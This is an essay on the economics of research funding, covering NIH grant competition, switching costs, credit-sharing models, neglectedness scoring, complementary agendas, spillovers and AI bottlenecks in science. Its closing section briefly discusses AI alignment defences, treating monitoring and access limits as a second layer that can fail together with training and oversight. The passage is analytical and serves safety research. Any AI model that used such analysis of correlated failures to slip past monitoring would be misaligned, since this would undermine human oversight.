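Over several decades, the supply of scientists can outgrow the funding available. In Statecraft's *What's Wrong with NIH Grants?*, Mike Lauer, who oversaw the NIH's external research funding until 2025, says that universities responded to the agency's growing budget by training and hiring many more scientists than it could support. Grants pay the salaries of professors, students and postdocs, plus overheads, so a university gains from hiring people it couldn't otherwise afford. Lauer says the NIH funded about 60% of applications in the 1950s but only 10% in 2025. Too much competition wastes scientists' time on applications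 that fail and may lead them to choose safer projects.

Interruptions in funding can also reduce the supply of researchers. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, used tax records to follow the staff of laboratories that depended on a single major NIH grant. When funding lapsed for more than 30 days, the chance that a staff member was no longer working in the United States rose by 3 percentage points, or 40%. About half of those who stopped working in the United States seem to have left the country for good. If another funder replaces the lost money a year later, some of the staff will already have gone.

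### The cost of changing direction

A field can also recruit experienced scientists from neighbouring fields. The best evidence on what this costs comes from Kyle Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), a study of how scientists respond when the NIH offers money for a topic it has chosen.

Most NIH grants go to projects that scientists propose themselves. The agency also issues targeted calls, which typically set aside $2 million to $3 million each for a narrow topic, such as therapies for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. In the online appendix, Myers quotes Thomas Insel, a former director of the National Institute of Mental Health, who said one purpose of these calls was to "open up fields that have been relatively neglected". The calls are therefore a fair test of what it costs to act on a high neglectedness score.

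Myers needed to know how far each scientist would have to move to answer each call. The measure comes from an algorithm that compares the text of the call with the abstracts of the scientist's earlier papers. It gives each topic in a document a weight, which is higher if the document mentions the topic often and if the topic is rare elsewhere. The similarity of two documents is then

similarity = sum over topics of (weight in the first × weight in the second)

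Two texts count as very similar if both mention an obscure virus many times, but not if both mention "cells". Suppose a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Myers's examples of possible next projects include a dengue vaccine in the same species, a DNA vaccine against a relative of HIV in monkeys, and a new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses. Each is roughly one standard deviation less similar to the Zika trial than the one before, though an outsider might call all three virology.

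Myers then looked at which scientists applied to which calls. The calls differed in how much money they offered and how close they were to each scientist's past work, so the choices show how much extra money it takes to draw scientists further from that work. The model also accounts for competition, since a scientist may avoid a generous call that many rivals will enter. *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein, 2019) reports that, in the 2018 version of the paper, one more competitor deterred scientists about as much as an $80,000 cut in the award.

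Similarity mattered far more than money. Moving a scientist by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to that version's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Put another way, scientists would expect roughly $4 million to change their work by 30%, a common amount of change in the data, according to Myers's *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*. That is much more than any of the NIH's common grants provide. Scientists would expect this much partly because single instruments often cost over $100,000, and partly because of their specialised knowledge, habits of thought and personal interest in a subject.

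The calls for proposals changed what the winners worked on. Myers compared winners with losers whose proposals were equally good, as the Azoulay study of NIH windfalls did. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call, but both effects faded after four or five years. A funder that wants a lasting field would therefore have to keep paying, or pay much more at the start.

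Targeted calls can still be a good use of money when switching costs are high. Myers also estimated the grants' productivity and found that more productive scientists seemed to pursue the targeted ones, which may more than offset the extra cost. The earlier version of the paper estimated that directed and undirected research had about the same costs and benefits. But when a productive scientist moves to a neglected topic, their previous topic loses their work. That loss belongs in an evaluator's estimate when comparing fields, just as w does for displaced money.

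The figures also apply to scientists who already have a specialism and a publication record. Doctoral students have much less to give up, so recruiting them may be a far cheaper way to add people to a field, if the research can wait until they finish training. Myers notes that almost no major funder pays scientists simply to change what their laboratories study.

### Counting dollars or counting people

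A field with 100 staff and $100 million of annual spending scores 8 for neglectedness on the 80,000 Hours scale if the evaluator counts people, and 6 if they count dollars. Either score works if the evaluator estimates tractability in the same unit, but the two tractability estimates can be quite different.

In the earlier example of a field with 100 researchers and $20 million, if 1% more research would be worth 1,000 years of healthy life, then so would one more researcher. If ε is 1, spending 1% more, or $200,000, adds only half a researcher, so each healthy year costs $400. An evaluator who assumed that 1% more money buys 1% more research would put the cost at $200. Adding a whole researcher takes about $400,000 a year, twice what the researcher earns. If nobody can join the field at any salary, a grant for more research achieves nothing, however neglected the field looks in dollars,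 and a donor would have to pay for training instead.

The same shortage makes the field a better choice for someone deciding on a career, because a qualified newcomer adds a full researcher to a field that already has the money to employ one. In a field like NIH-funded biomedicine, where many qualified people compete for each grant, an extra grant funds someone who was ready to start. But an extra scientist who wins a grant mostly takes it from the next applicant in line, so the field gains only the difference between their two projects.

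## How researchers choose topics, and what an empty field signals

Researchers look for topics that seem important and solvable and that will bring them credit. A field may therefore be small because others looked at it and judged it unpromising, yet estimates that divide by headcount score it higher for being small. Whether the higher score is justified depends on how researchers choose topics and on how closely the credit they seek matches the good they do.

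### Sharing the credit

Suppose four researchers can each work on either topic A, worth 100 if solved, or topic B, worth 60. If n people work on a topic, the chance of a solution is 1 − 0.5^n. Credit is proportional to the solution's value, and everyone on the topic expects an equal share.

| People on the topic | Chance of a solution | Expected value of A | Each person's share of A | Expected value of B | Each person's share of B |
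|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 75% | 75 | 37.5 | 45 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 87.5 | 29.2 | 52.5 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 93.75% | 93.75 | 23.4 | 56.25 | 14.1 |

The researchers settle with three on A and one on B. The person on B expects 30 and would expect only 23.4 as the fourth person on A. Each person on A expects 29.2 and would expect only 22.5 as the second person on B, so nobody wants to move. The total expected value is 117.5.

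Putting two people on each topic would be better, with a total expected value of 120. But someone on B could then raise their own share of the credit from 22.5 to 29.2 by switching to A. The switch would add only 12.5 to the expected value of A and take 15 from B. The other 16.7 of the switcher's credit would come from the two people already on A.

The lost value is only about 2% of the total, but the next person's choice matters much more. With three researchers on A and one on B, a fifth adds 6.25 on A or 15 on B, a ratio of 2.4. An evaluator who assumes the topics are equally tractable and divides worth by headcount gets 100/3 for A and 60 for B, a ratio of 1.8. The evaluator picks the right topic but understates its advantage, because the chance of success here levels off faster than it would under logarithmic returns.

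The formula can also be wrong in the other direction. A topic C might be worth 600 but give a group of any size only a tenth of the chance of success it would have on A or B. The first person on C would add an expected 30 and the second 15, the same as on B. With one person on each, however, the formula scores C at 600 and B at 60.

There is a general reason for this. If researchers have moved around until everyone's expected share is the same, then

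worth / headcount = expected share / chance of a solution

The topics with the highest scores are therefore those with the lowest chance of success at their present number of researchers. That chance may be low because too few people work on the topic, as with B, which is a good reason to join, or because the problem is very hard, as with C. An evaluator can't distinguish these cases from worth and headcount alone.

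### The division of scientific labour

The equal-shares rule comes from *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, by the philosopher Kitcher (1990). Kitcher imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that a chemist working alone has a better chance with X-rays. High-minded chemists each choose the more promising method, so they all use X-rays. If only model-building can work, they never find the structure. Chemists who just want the prize compare the methods by dividing each one's chance of success by the number of people using it, so some of them switch to model-building.

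Suppose there are 100 chemists, X-rays have a 60% chance of working with unlimited effort, model-building has a 30% chance, and only one of them can work. Suppose also that n people achieve a share 1 − e^(−0.1n) of a method's potential. (The numbers are illustrative, but the curve is one of Kitcher's.)

| How chemists choose | X-rays | Model-building | Chance of finding the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
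| Each picks the more promising method | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| Each maximises their chance of the prize | 67 | 33 | 88.8% |
| A planner assigns them | 53 | 47 | 89.4% |

Selfish chemists do almost as well as the planner, but their choices remove nearly all the information from the headcounts. Twice as many people use the method with twice the potential, so potential divided by headcount is about the same for both methods, and an evaluator who assumed equal tractability would be indifferent between them. But one more chemist would raise the chance of success about 15 times as much by building models as by using the other method, though only by a tenth of a percentage point.

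In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) argues that giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first helps to divide scientific labour efficiently. This rule is especially suitable when a second discovery of the same thing adds little. Strevens also considered a scheme called Marge, which rewards scientists according to how much they raise their project's chance of success. In the four-person example, Marge would produce the best split, because a third person on A adds 12.5 but would add 15 on B.

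These results assume that scientists know what everyone else is working on. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, dropped that assumption in a simulation of 500 scientists under Marge. The scientists chose between two projects with the same payoff and the same maximum chance of success, but one, the harder project, needed more people to reach that maximum. Each scientist could see only the choices of others within a certain distance, which represented how well they communicated. At about 24 units, where everyone could see everyone else, most worked on the harder project. At 12 units or less, most worked on the easier one, and below 7 units nobody worked on the harder one. Here the harder project is empty only because scientists don't know that it is empty, so an evaluator who counts the people in each field can be useful.

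A topic can also stay empty when everyone knows it is good. Kitcher considers methods that achieve little until they have a critical mass of workers. With the same 60% and 30% potentials, suppose 20 people are enough to realise all of a method's potential, and all 100 chemists use X-rays. Each has a 0.6% chance of the prize. On Kitcher's curve, a chemist who switches alone has about a 0.2% chance, so nobody switches. If a laboratory of ten switches together, each member has a 1.5% chance. Kitcher concludes that laboratory directors who can take their graduate students with them make a community more flexible. A funder who can pay for ten people at once can have the same effect, but someone choosing a career can't move a group this way.

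### Too many people on the best problems

Economists have studied the same choice for companies. In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) find that competing companies put too much effort into the problems with the highest returns and tackle them too soon. In a 2017 draft, they say this happens because nobody owns an unsolved problem. A company that joins the race to solve one reduces its rivals' chances of winning but doesn't have to compensate them. Companies keep joining until the best problems are worth no more to each of them than the worst problem anyone is working on. Likewise, in the four-person example, each person on A earns about as much as the person on B.

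If researchers solve good problems too soon, the problems still open are worse on average than those a planner would have left. An evaluator looking for neglected problems has to choose from the ones still open.

But the most valuable topics aren't always the most crowded. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, show that companies may race towards easy but less valuable inventions, or choose difficult ones because they can keep more of the value. So a topic may be crowded because it is important, easy or profitable, and an evaluator has to find out which before deciding how much weight to give a small headcount elsewhere.

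### Races to solve the same protein

Structural biology has unusually good data on duplicated research. Two teams often work out the shape of the same protein without knowing about each other, and journals require both to deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that keeps results hidden until about the time of publication. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the deposit and release dates to identify 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. The count covers only races where both teams had finished before either result came out, so it misses teams that gave up earlier.

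The losing paper received 21% fewer citations than if it had won and ended up with 44% of the pair's total, so credit is much closer to an equal split than to winner-takes-all. This gives researchers less reason to hurry, but does little to keep them off a popular topic, since even the losers do fairly well.

Scientists seem to overestimate the risk of being scooped. In a survey of 822 structural biologists, respondents put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, and the resulting loss of citations at 59%. The actual chance was 3%. Multiplying chance by loss gives an expected loss of about 16% of a paper's citations by the scientists' estimates, but 0.6% based on the data. This exaggerated fear may keep some people away from crowded topics, which would partly correct the tendency to overcrowd them.

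In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein examine which proteins attract races. They predicted the citations for 20,434 protein structures from facts scientists would have known in advance, such as the organism, the gene and the number of earlier papers. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were about 4 percentage points (60%) more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Teams also finished them more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, which the archive measures objectively.

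To test whether promising proteins are simply harder to solve, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to cover a wide range of proteins, and who cared less about publishing first. The link between promise and low quality was weaker among these groups, which suggests that competition explains part of it. Later teams usually repeated the experiments and recovered most of the lost quality, at an estimated cost of between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

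An extra researcher on a popular topic can therefore do less good than the returns curve suggests, because their arrival may make everyone else rush. However, the differences in crowding are modest. The most promising structures were in a race a little over 10% of the time, compared with just under 6% for the least promising.

Duplication also doesn't mean there is too much research overall. Myers cites a calibrated model by Jones and Williams from 2000, in which research spending would fall by about 35% if companies accounted for duplication, but rise by about 140% if they accounted for the benefits to consumers.

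### Why some genes have so few papers

Human genes are a good test of whether researchers neglect valuable topics, because each gene is a clearly defined topic whose importance can be measured independently of its popularity. Genome-wide association studies compare the DNA of many people, without choosing genes in advance, to find variants linked to disease. Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero (2026), in *Academic Bubbles*, measured each gene's importance by the number of diseases linked to it and examined 857,025 papers from 1980 to 2018. Only 23% were about understudied genes, meaning those with fewer earlier papers than the median gene.

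Papers about understudied genes received 0.2 fewer citations a year than papers about well-studied genes of similar importance, a gap of about 7% of the 2.85 average. The comparison also controls for journal, disease area and lead researcher.

Well-studied genes may still be more promising in ways that the disease count misses. Lowery and colleagues therefore looked at which human genes have a counterpart in mice. These genes are easier to study in the laboratory and have attracted more papers. If a mouse counterpart affects citations only by making a gene more popular, it can serve as an instrument, a source of variation in crowding that is unrelated to the gene's promise. With this method, the penalty for an understudied gene rises to 11 citations a year, or 6.9 between papers by the same lead researcher.

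Both figures exceed the total citations of an average paper, so they are hard to believe as typical effects. A mouse counterpart lowers the chance that a paper is about an understudied gene by only 1.5 percentage points, and the estimate of 11 comes from dividing a citation difference of about 0.16 by 0.015. If mouse experiments improve papers enough to earn an extra 0.16 citations a year, crowding need not have any effect. The 7% penalty is the safer estimate, though it may include some unmeasured differences in promise.

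Consistent with the penalty, senior scientists and those employed directly by the NIH, who depend less on citations for advancement, work on less crowded genes. Research on crowded genes receives more citations from clinical studies but fewer from company patents, so it isn't clear that crowding reflects usefulness.

In the theory behind the study, researchers earn citations for working on an established topic even if it turns out not to matter, but earn nothing while searching for a new one. If their careers depend heavily on citations, they keep working on a topic after bad news about it, creating an "academic bubble". Rewarding researchers only when a topic succeeds would prevent bubbles, but it would also make research much riskier for each of them and tempt them to leave the work to others. Too few people, or none, might then do research. Lowery and colleagues call this a coordination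 failure, and it affects research as a whole rather than a single topic. Society may therefore have to tolerate some crowding to get any research done.

Citations only partly explain which topics researchers choose. *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade* (2011) reports that a link to disease attracts researchers to a protein but is sometimes not enough, and that the availability of tools for studying the protein in the laboratory matters most. Scientists become much less reluctant to study neglected proteins once tools are available, which suggests that many of these proteins were neglected for lack of tools rather than lack of importance. Another researcher entering the field would still lack the tools, so a high neglectedness score is a much better reason to fund tool development than to fund another ordinary project.

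Researchers also drop neglected genes after their own experiments have pointed to them. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* finds that this happens between genome-wide experiments and the reporting of their results.

### Barren, unfashionable or valued by few

By the 1790s, only a handful of chemists still worked on phlogiston, a substance they thought burning materials gave off. In the 1920s and 1930s, only a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, still worked on Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move. Apparently rigorous calculations suggested that moving them would take impossibly large forces. Both fields would have scored very well on neglectedness, but only the movement of the continents turned out to be real.

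Kitcher thinks science was better off having a few people in each field, given what anyone knew at the time. But an evaluator deciding where to send the next person needs to know how likely an empty field is to be barren. It may instead be empty because it is unfashionable, so good work there earns little credit, or because its results would benefit people few funders care about.

Suppose an evaluator has a list of equally important topics. Half are promising, with a 10% chance of a solution for each doubling of effort, and half are barren, with no chance. Each topic has either 100 researchers or 10. Because most people have left the barren topics or never entered them, 80% of those topics have 10 researchers, compared with 20% of the promising ones.

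Among 100 promising and 100 barren topics, 20 of the promising ones and 80 of the barren ones are then small, so a small topic has a 20% chance of being promising and a large topic has an 80% chance. Average tractability is 2% for small topics and 8% for large ones, which reduces a small topic's tenfold advantage in neglectedness to 2.5-fold under logarithmic returns. The table shows how this result changes with the share of promising topics that stay small.

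| Share of promising topics that are small | Chance that a small topic is promising | Chance that a large topic is promising | Value of one more person on a small topic, relative to a large one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 83% | 0.7 times |
| 20% | 20% | 80% | 2.5 times |
| 70% | 47% | 60% | 7.8 times |

If researchers nearly always find the promising topics, as in the top row, a small field is a slightly worse choice than a large one, despite having a tenth of the people. A small field keeps most of its advantage if something deters researchers from promising and barren topics alike.

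This is one way to interpret the condition in 80,000 Hours' framework that people should be neglecting the problem for bad reasons. A bad reason is one that would have kept the field small even if it were promising. For example, researchers might get little credit for the work, find it hard to switch topics, or need several others to start at the same time, or the benefits might go mainly to people who can't pay for research. Good reasons include that many capable people have tried and failed, or that the work needs a result another field hasn't produced yet.

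A field's small size is also evidence about the problem's importance. If nobody else thinks the problem matters, the evaluator may care about people whom others ignore, or may have misjudged the problem. A difference in values explains the empty field without giving any reason to doubt tractability, but a disagreement about facts should make the evaluator less confident in their own judgment.

### The case against relying on neglectedness

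Some critics would give neglectedness much less weight or drop it. Researchers usually know their own subjects better than an outside evaluator, and they already have reason to look for topics with few rivals. If they do this well, an empty field is more likely to be unpromising than overlooked. Someone attached to a problem can also easily think of a bad reason others might have for neglecting it. And *Against neglectedness* argued that a new field may lack the groundwork that would make later research productive.

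These are good objections to choosing a field because it is empty, but its size still belongs in the calculation, since converting tractability per doubling into good per person requires knowing how many people a doubling would take. The four-person example also shows that credit can leave a large difference in marginal value even when everyone is well informed and chooses sensibly. Evaluators should estimate tractability from the content of the research where possible, and use headcount as evidence of it mainly when they have little else. Someone who has read the failed attempts and already lowered their estimate of tractability because of them shouldn't lower it again because the field is small.

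Checking whether researchers who don't need the credit work on a topic can help an evaluator identify bad reasons for its neglect. If tenured scientists and government laboratories work on a topic that younger university scientists avoid, career incentives are a likely explanation. If all these groups avoid it, the evaluator has more reason to suspect that the topic is unlikely to yield results. This is weak evidence, since senior scientists may just be continuing work they began decades ago.

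The field's history is often more informative. Suppose two fields have five researchers each, but one has had 20 person-years of work and the other 2,000, without success in either. The 80,000 Hours scale counts current staff, so it rates them as equally neglected. Under the box model with an upper limit of 100,000 person-years, the next person-year has about a 0.6% chance of solving the problem in the new field and about a 0.013% chance in the abandoned one. A new instrument or method could make the abandoned field promising again, because the earlier failures are only weak evidence about what the new method can do.

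## When the value of one agenda depends on another

A new instrument can revive an abandoned field, but only if researchers return to use it. The instrument and the experiments it makes possible each get part of their value from the other, so an evaluator can't determine the importance of either one alone. The same is often true of research agendas, meaning lines of work with their own methods and questions. Two agendas are complements if progress on one raises the value of progress on the other, and substitutes if progress on one lowers it.

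### Two agendas and one prize

Suppose agenda A has a 50% chance of success and agenda B has a 10% chance, independently of A. Solving the whole problem is worth 100. A grant can raise either agenda's chance of success by ten percentage points.

| What the solution requires | Expected value now | Gain from adding 0.1 to A | Gain from adding 0.1 to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agendas | 5 | 1 | 5 |
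| Either agenda | 55 | 9 | 5 |

If the solution requires both agendas to succeed, success on A is useful only when B also succeeds, which happens one time in ten. If either is enough, success on A matters only when B fails, which happens nine times in ten. The better grant is B in the first case and A in the second, even though the agendas themselves are the same. An evaluator who gave each agenda the full importance of 100 would value all of these grants equally, at 10.

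More generally, let a and b be the two chances of success. Let s_A and s_B be the value of succeeding with only one agenda, and let c be whatever having both adds to or takes away from the sum of those two values. Then

expected value = s_A·a + s_B·b + c·a·b

value of raising a = s_A + c·b

The number c is the cross-derivative, the rate at which the value of work on A changes as B's prospects improve. It is 100 when the solution requires both agendas, −100 when either is enough, and zero when each has a separate prize. The three-factor product has no term for it. The product still gives the right answer for A if the evaluator sets A's importance at s_A + c·b, but that figure changes with B's prospects. If another funder raises B's chance of success from 10% to 60%, the value of the grant to A rises from 1 to 6 when both agendas are required and falls from 9 to 4 when either is enough.

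A funder large enough to change both agendas should value them together. When the solution requires both, raising A's chance of success to 90% gains 4 and raising B's to 90% gains 40, but doing both gains 76.

Money should go to the weaker of the two complements here because the grants add equal percentage points, but this is not a general rule. If the same money instead raised either chance by a tenth of its present level, to 55% for A or 11% for B, both grants would gain 0.5.

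### O-rings and weak links

The standard model of complements in economics comes from Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because the O-rings, one of those components, malfunctioned in the temperature at launch. In Kremer's model, a product takes n tasks, and a mistake in any of them can ruin it. Leaving out machinery,

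expected output = n · B · q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ

Here B is output per worker when everyone performs perfectly, and each q is the expected share of the product's value that remains after one task. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of losing all the value or a guaranteed loss of 5% of it.

A ten-step research programme with a q of 0.9 at every step keeps 35% of its potential value, and one with a q of 0.95 keeps 60%. Raising one step from 0.9 to 1 adds 3.9 percentage points if the other nine steps are at 0.9, but 6.3 points if they are at 0.95. Improving a step is worth more when the other steps are more reliable, which is why firms in Kremer's model group workers of similar skill.

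When a programme succeeds only if all its stages do, funders who use strong groups to strengthen weak projects can lower the expected number of successes. Suppose two programmes have two stages each, and a funder can assign one group to each stage, choosing from two groups that succeed 90% of the time and two that succeed 50% of the time. Putting both strong groups on the same programme gives 0.81 + 0.25, or 1.06 expected successes, compared with 0.9 if each programme gets one strong group.

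Kremer also finds that when tasks are done in sequence, the most reliable workers should do the last ones, because a late mistake ruins more finished work. In research, the order affects how much money a funder can save. If the solution requires both A and B, a funder who tries A first will see it fail and can cancel B half the time, whereas trying B first makes it possible to cancel A nine times out of ten. The funder should therefore usually start with the agenda less likely to succeed, unless it costs much more.

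The O-ring model assumes that two mediocre workers can't replace one good one. In research, two weaker attempts can often replace a stronger one. If two independent attempts at a step each have a 50% chance of success, there is a 75% chance that at least one succeeds. Rival attempts at the same step are therefore substitutes, even though the steps of a programme are complements.

Many cases fall between these extremes. Economists describe them with the elasticity of substitution, σ (the Greek letter sigma), which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a standard formula for it. With two equally weighted inputs, x and y, it becomes

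output = (½·x^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·y^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, output is the square root of x·y. The table shows what happens when one agenda has had ten times as much work as the other.

| σ | Effect of doubling work on the smaller agenda | Effect of doubling work on the larger agenda | Value of one more unit on the smaller agenda, relative to the larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | +100% | none | only the smaller has any value |
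| 0.5 | +83% | +5% | 100 times |
| 1 | +41% | +41% | 10 times |
| 2 | +21% | +73% | 3.2 times |
| Unlimited | +9% | +91% | equal |

The last column is the ratio of work, 10, raised to the power 1/σ, so 1/σ plays the same role here as η did for returns curves. Dividing by the amount of work favors the smaller agenda by the right amount only if σ is about 1. When the two agendas are hard to substitute for each other, σ is well below 1, and the smaller one should be favored much more.

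The case where either agenda is enough is more extreme than the bottom row, because a second success adds nothing. Real projects can combine both patterns. In the model of *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, production inputs are complements, but the final products are close substitutes, so the best products matter disproportionately. A vaccine programme is similar. Each candidate needs a working antigen, a delivery method and a trial, but the world may need only the best candidate.

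The value of σ for a given pair of agendas is hard to know. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1 for the tasks that make up the US economy. They calculate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth in private business up to 2023 would not have happened, because the tasks people still did by hand would have limited the gains from better machines. That result depends partly on their assumed σ and on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks firms automated in which year. It is a poor guide to two particular lines of research, so an evaluator has to judge from their content what each could achieve without the other.

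### Counting the prize twice

If a solution worth 100 requires two agendas, the supporters of each can truthfully say that the world would lose 100 without their agenda, and adding the two claims gives 200. If either agenda is enough and both succeed, removing one loses nothing, so the same method gives a total of zero.

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) encountered this problem when tracing company patents back to NIH-funded research. A patent cites 14 publications on average, and these can come from several funded areas. An extra $10 million for an area appears to produce 18.4 more patents if every area gets full credit for each patent, but 2.5 if the areas share the credit. The higher figure would be right for a single area if inventors needed every publication they cited, but even then, adding up the figures for different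 areas would count some patents more than once.

Shapley values are a principled way to share credit. A contributor's Shapley value is the amount it adds when it arrives, averaged over all the orders in which the contributors could arrive. If the solution requires both agendas, the second to arrive adds 100, and if either is enough, the first adds 100. Each agenda arrives first in one of the two possible orders, so its Shapley value is 50 in both cases. Shapley values always add up to the value of what the contributors achieved together.

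Using Shapley values can prevent funders from together spending more than a solution is worth. Suppose a solution worth 100 requires two agendas, and two funders are each deciding whether to pay 60 for one of them. If each assumes that the other will pay, both expect a gain of 100 for a cost of 60, and together they spend 120. If they instead valued each agenda at its Shapley value of 50, both would correctly decline.

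But once one funder has paid and can't get the money back, the other should go ahead, because 60 now buys 100. A funder deciding at the margin needs to know how much the next grant adds to work that will happen anyway, and Shapley values don't measure that. In the first example, with both agendas required, the present expected value of 5 splits equally into 2.5 for each, even though the next grant does five times as much good on B. Treating the grant to B as a third contributor doesn't help, because the grant adds 5 only in the orders where A comes before it. Its Shapley value is therefore 2.5, and a funder who relied on that figure would refuse to pay 3 for a grant that adds 5.

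### Benefits outside the funded field

Research can also be useful to people working on a different problem. This spillover raises an agenda's importance even if the agenda's value doesn't depend on progress in the other field. To measure spillovers between diseases, Azoulay and colleagues divided NIH funding into 14,085 combinations of a disease, a scientific area and a year, such as cancer research based on cell signalling in a given year.

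They measured each area's windfall, or unexpected extra money, from the 25 applications on either side of the NIH's funding cut-off, where luck largely determines which ones succeed. They assumed that an area would normally win funding for half of its applications in that range, and counted any funding above that as a windfall. They estimated how many patents the windfalls led to, wherever the patents appeared and however long they took.

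Their preferred estimate is 2.7 extra company patents per $10 million. (The figure of 2.3 in the summary by Myers counts only patents that cite NIH-funded papers.) When they split the patents by disease, the same money led to 1.4 extra patents for the disease it was meant for and 2.2 for other diseases. These add up to more than 2.7 because they come from separate estimates with wide margins of error. A simpler comparison that doesn't rely on windfalls gives 2.7 for the same disease and 2.3 for others, so the data don't support anything more precise than "about half". Part of the explanation is that much NIH research is basic. For example, the National Cancer Institute might fund a study of cell division in frog embryos, and the results could also help people who study ageing or the regrowth of tissue.

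Spillovers seem at least as large in energy technology. Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, studied grants of $150,000 to $1 million from the US Department of Energy to small firms. Their estimate relies on top-ups from some states, which add 25% to 100% to a grant, so a technology gets the extra money only if its firms happen to be in those states. Myers and Lanahan compared the text of the department's calls for proposals with the text of patents to see which of about 10,000 patent classes were close to what the department had asked for.

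| Extra patents per $1 million | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.94 | 100% |
| By the firms that received grants | 0.75 | 26% |
| In technologies close to the call | 1.10 | 37% |
| In technologies at a medium distance | 1.17 | 40% |
| In distant technologies | 0.67 | 23% |

One New Hampshire firm's first grant was for monitoring contaminated ground, and the firm now supplies companies that store heat in aquifers. Tracing citations would have missed about half of the spillovers, according to Myers's slides on the study.

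An evaluator who counted only patents in the intended disease, or in the technologies closest to the call, would miss between half and two-thirds of the total. If every field had the same proportion of spillovers, all the estimates would be too low by the same factor and the ranking wouldn't change, but the proportion probably varies. Dyevre (2024) finds that patents from publicly funded research draw more on science than those from private research, and that later patents in a wider range of classes cite them. A narrow count of benefits is therefore likely to undervalue basic research compared with applied work. The correction is modest, though, because doubling a field's importance adds only 0.6 points on the 80,000 Hours scale.

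### When AI speeds up one stage

The stages of a research project are complements too, and AI is changing which stage limits the others. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection, and 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may overrepresent frequent AI users.

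Of the scientists who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. In a laboratory science, checking a prediction may mean doing the experiment. In an interview for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu said the study didn't assess the quality of the waiting hypotheses, though he suspected many were worth considering. If many of them are poor, extra testing would achieve less than the growing backlog suggests.

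Suppose a laboratory generates ten hypotheses a month and can test ten, and AI then triples the number it generates. If the laboratory chooses which ones to test at random, it makes no more discoveries than before, and generating even more hypotheses would not help. Extra testing capacity was worthless when the laboratory had no untested hypotheses, but now it can lead to more discoveries. If scientists can tell which hypotheses are most promising, they benefit from the longer list because they can test the best ten of thirty. Methods for choosing among hypotheses are therefore worth more when there are more to choose from.

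The size of the bottleneck depends on the field. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) combines 207,000 research sessions with an economic model of what automation could achieve. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that if AI did all non-physical work and budgets stayed the same, output would rise 15- to 16-fold in fields such as computing and mathematics. In biology, chemistry and materials science, where physical tasks take up about 40% of researchers' time, it would rise only three- to fourfold. With today's AI, output in the model rises by a factor of 2.02 in statistics and 1.41 in chemistry. These simulations don't fully account for the cost of equipment and materials or the quality of the hypotheses.

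In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman describes two AI systems, Co-Scientist and Robin, that took hours to review literature, refine hypotheses and interpret data, work that would typically take a research team weeks or months. How much this shortens a project depends on how much of the project's time goes to such work. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, doing 5% of a project a hundred times faster cuts the total time by less than 5%. The same rule makes removing the remaining bottleneck very valuable. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the example of AI that matches patients to clinical trials, which could ease the shortage of participants. A field with little spare testing capacity may therefore gain little from another theorist but a lot from a shared laboratory, a difference that a single score for the field's importance, neglectedness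 and tractability can't show.

### Layers, rivals and inputs in alignment research

Some agendas in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, depend on one another in several ways. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes two lines of defence. Better training and oversight should give a model the right goals, and monitoring and limits on access should prevent harm if it has the wrong ones.

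Such layers are substitutes in the economic sense, since either can stop a given failure, although people often call them complementary. If one layer stops 90% of dangerous actions and an independent one stops 50%, 5% get through. Adding the second layer reduces the share that gets through by 5 percentage points, but would reduce it by 50 if the first layer didn't exist.

The layers may also fail together. If every action that gets past the first layer would also get past the second, 10% of actions get past both and the second layer adds no protection. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, therefore compare seven alignment techniques by the conditions under which each would fail. A mediocre technique that fails under different conditions from those already in use can add more than a better technique that shares their weaknesses.

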